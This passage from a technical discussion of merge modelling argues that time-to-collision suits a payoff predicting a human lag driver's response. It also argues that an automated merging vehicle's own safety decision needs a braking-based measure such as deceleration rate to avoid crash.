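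Neither advantage favours TTC over DRAC, which needs the same two measurements and only slightly more arithmetic. The better reason to keep TTC is that drivers can perceive it from the growing image of the vehicle ahead. To judge how hard they will have to brake, which is what DRAC measures, they also need the closing speed, which they can't see as directly. A payoff meant to predict a human lag driver's choice should contain what that driver perceives, even if it is a poor measure of danger.

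An automated subject vehicle has to predict the lag driver's response and decide whether merging is safe, and these tasks need different payoffs. At a TTC of 3 seconds, a lag driver may respond similarly to closing speeds of 5 m/s and 20 m/s. If the automated vehicle used the same TTC payoff for its own decision, it would accept both merges equally readily, although the merge at 20 m/s requires four times the braking and risks a far worse crash.
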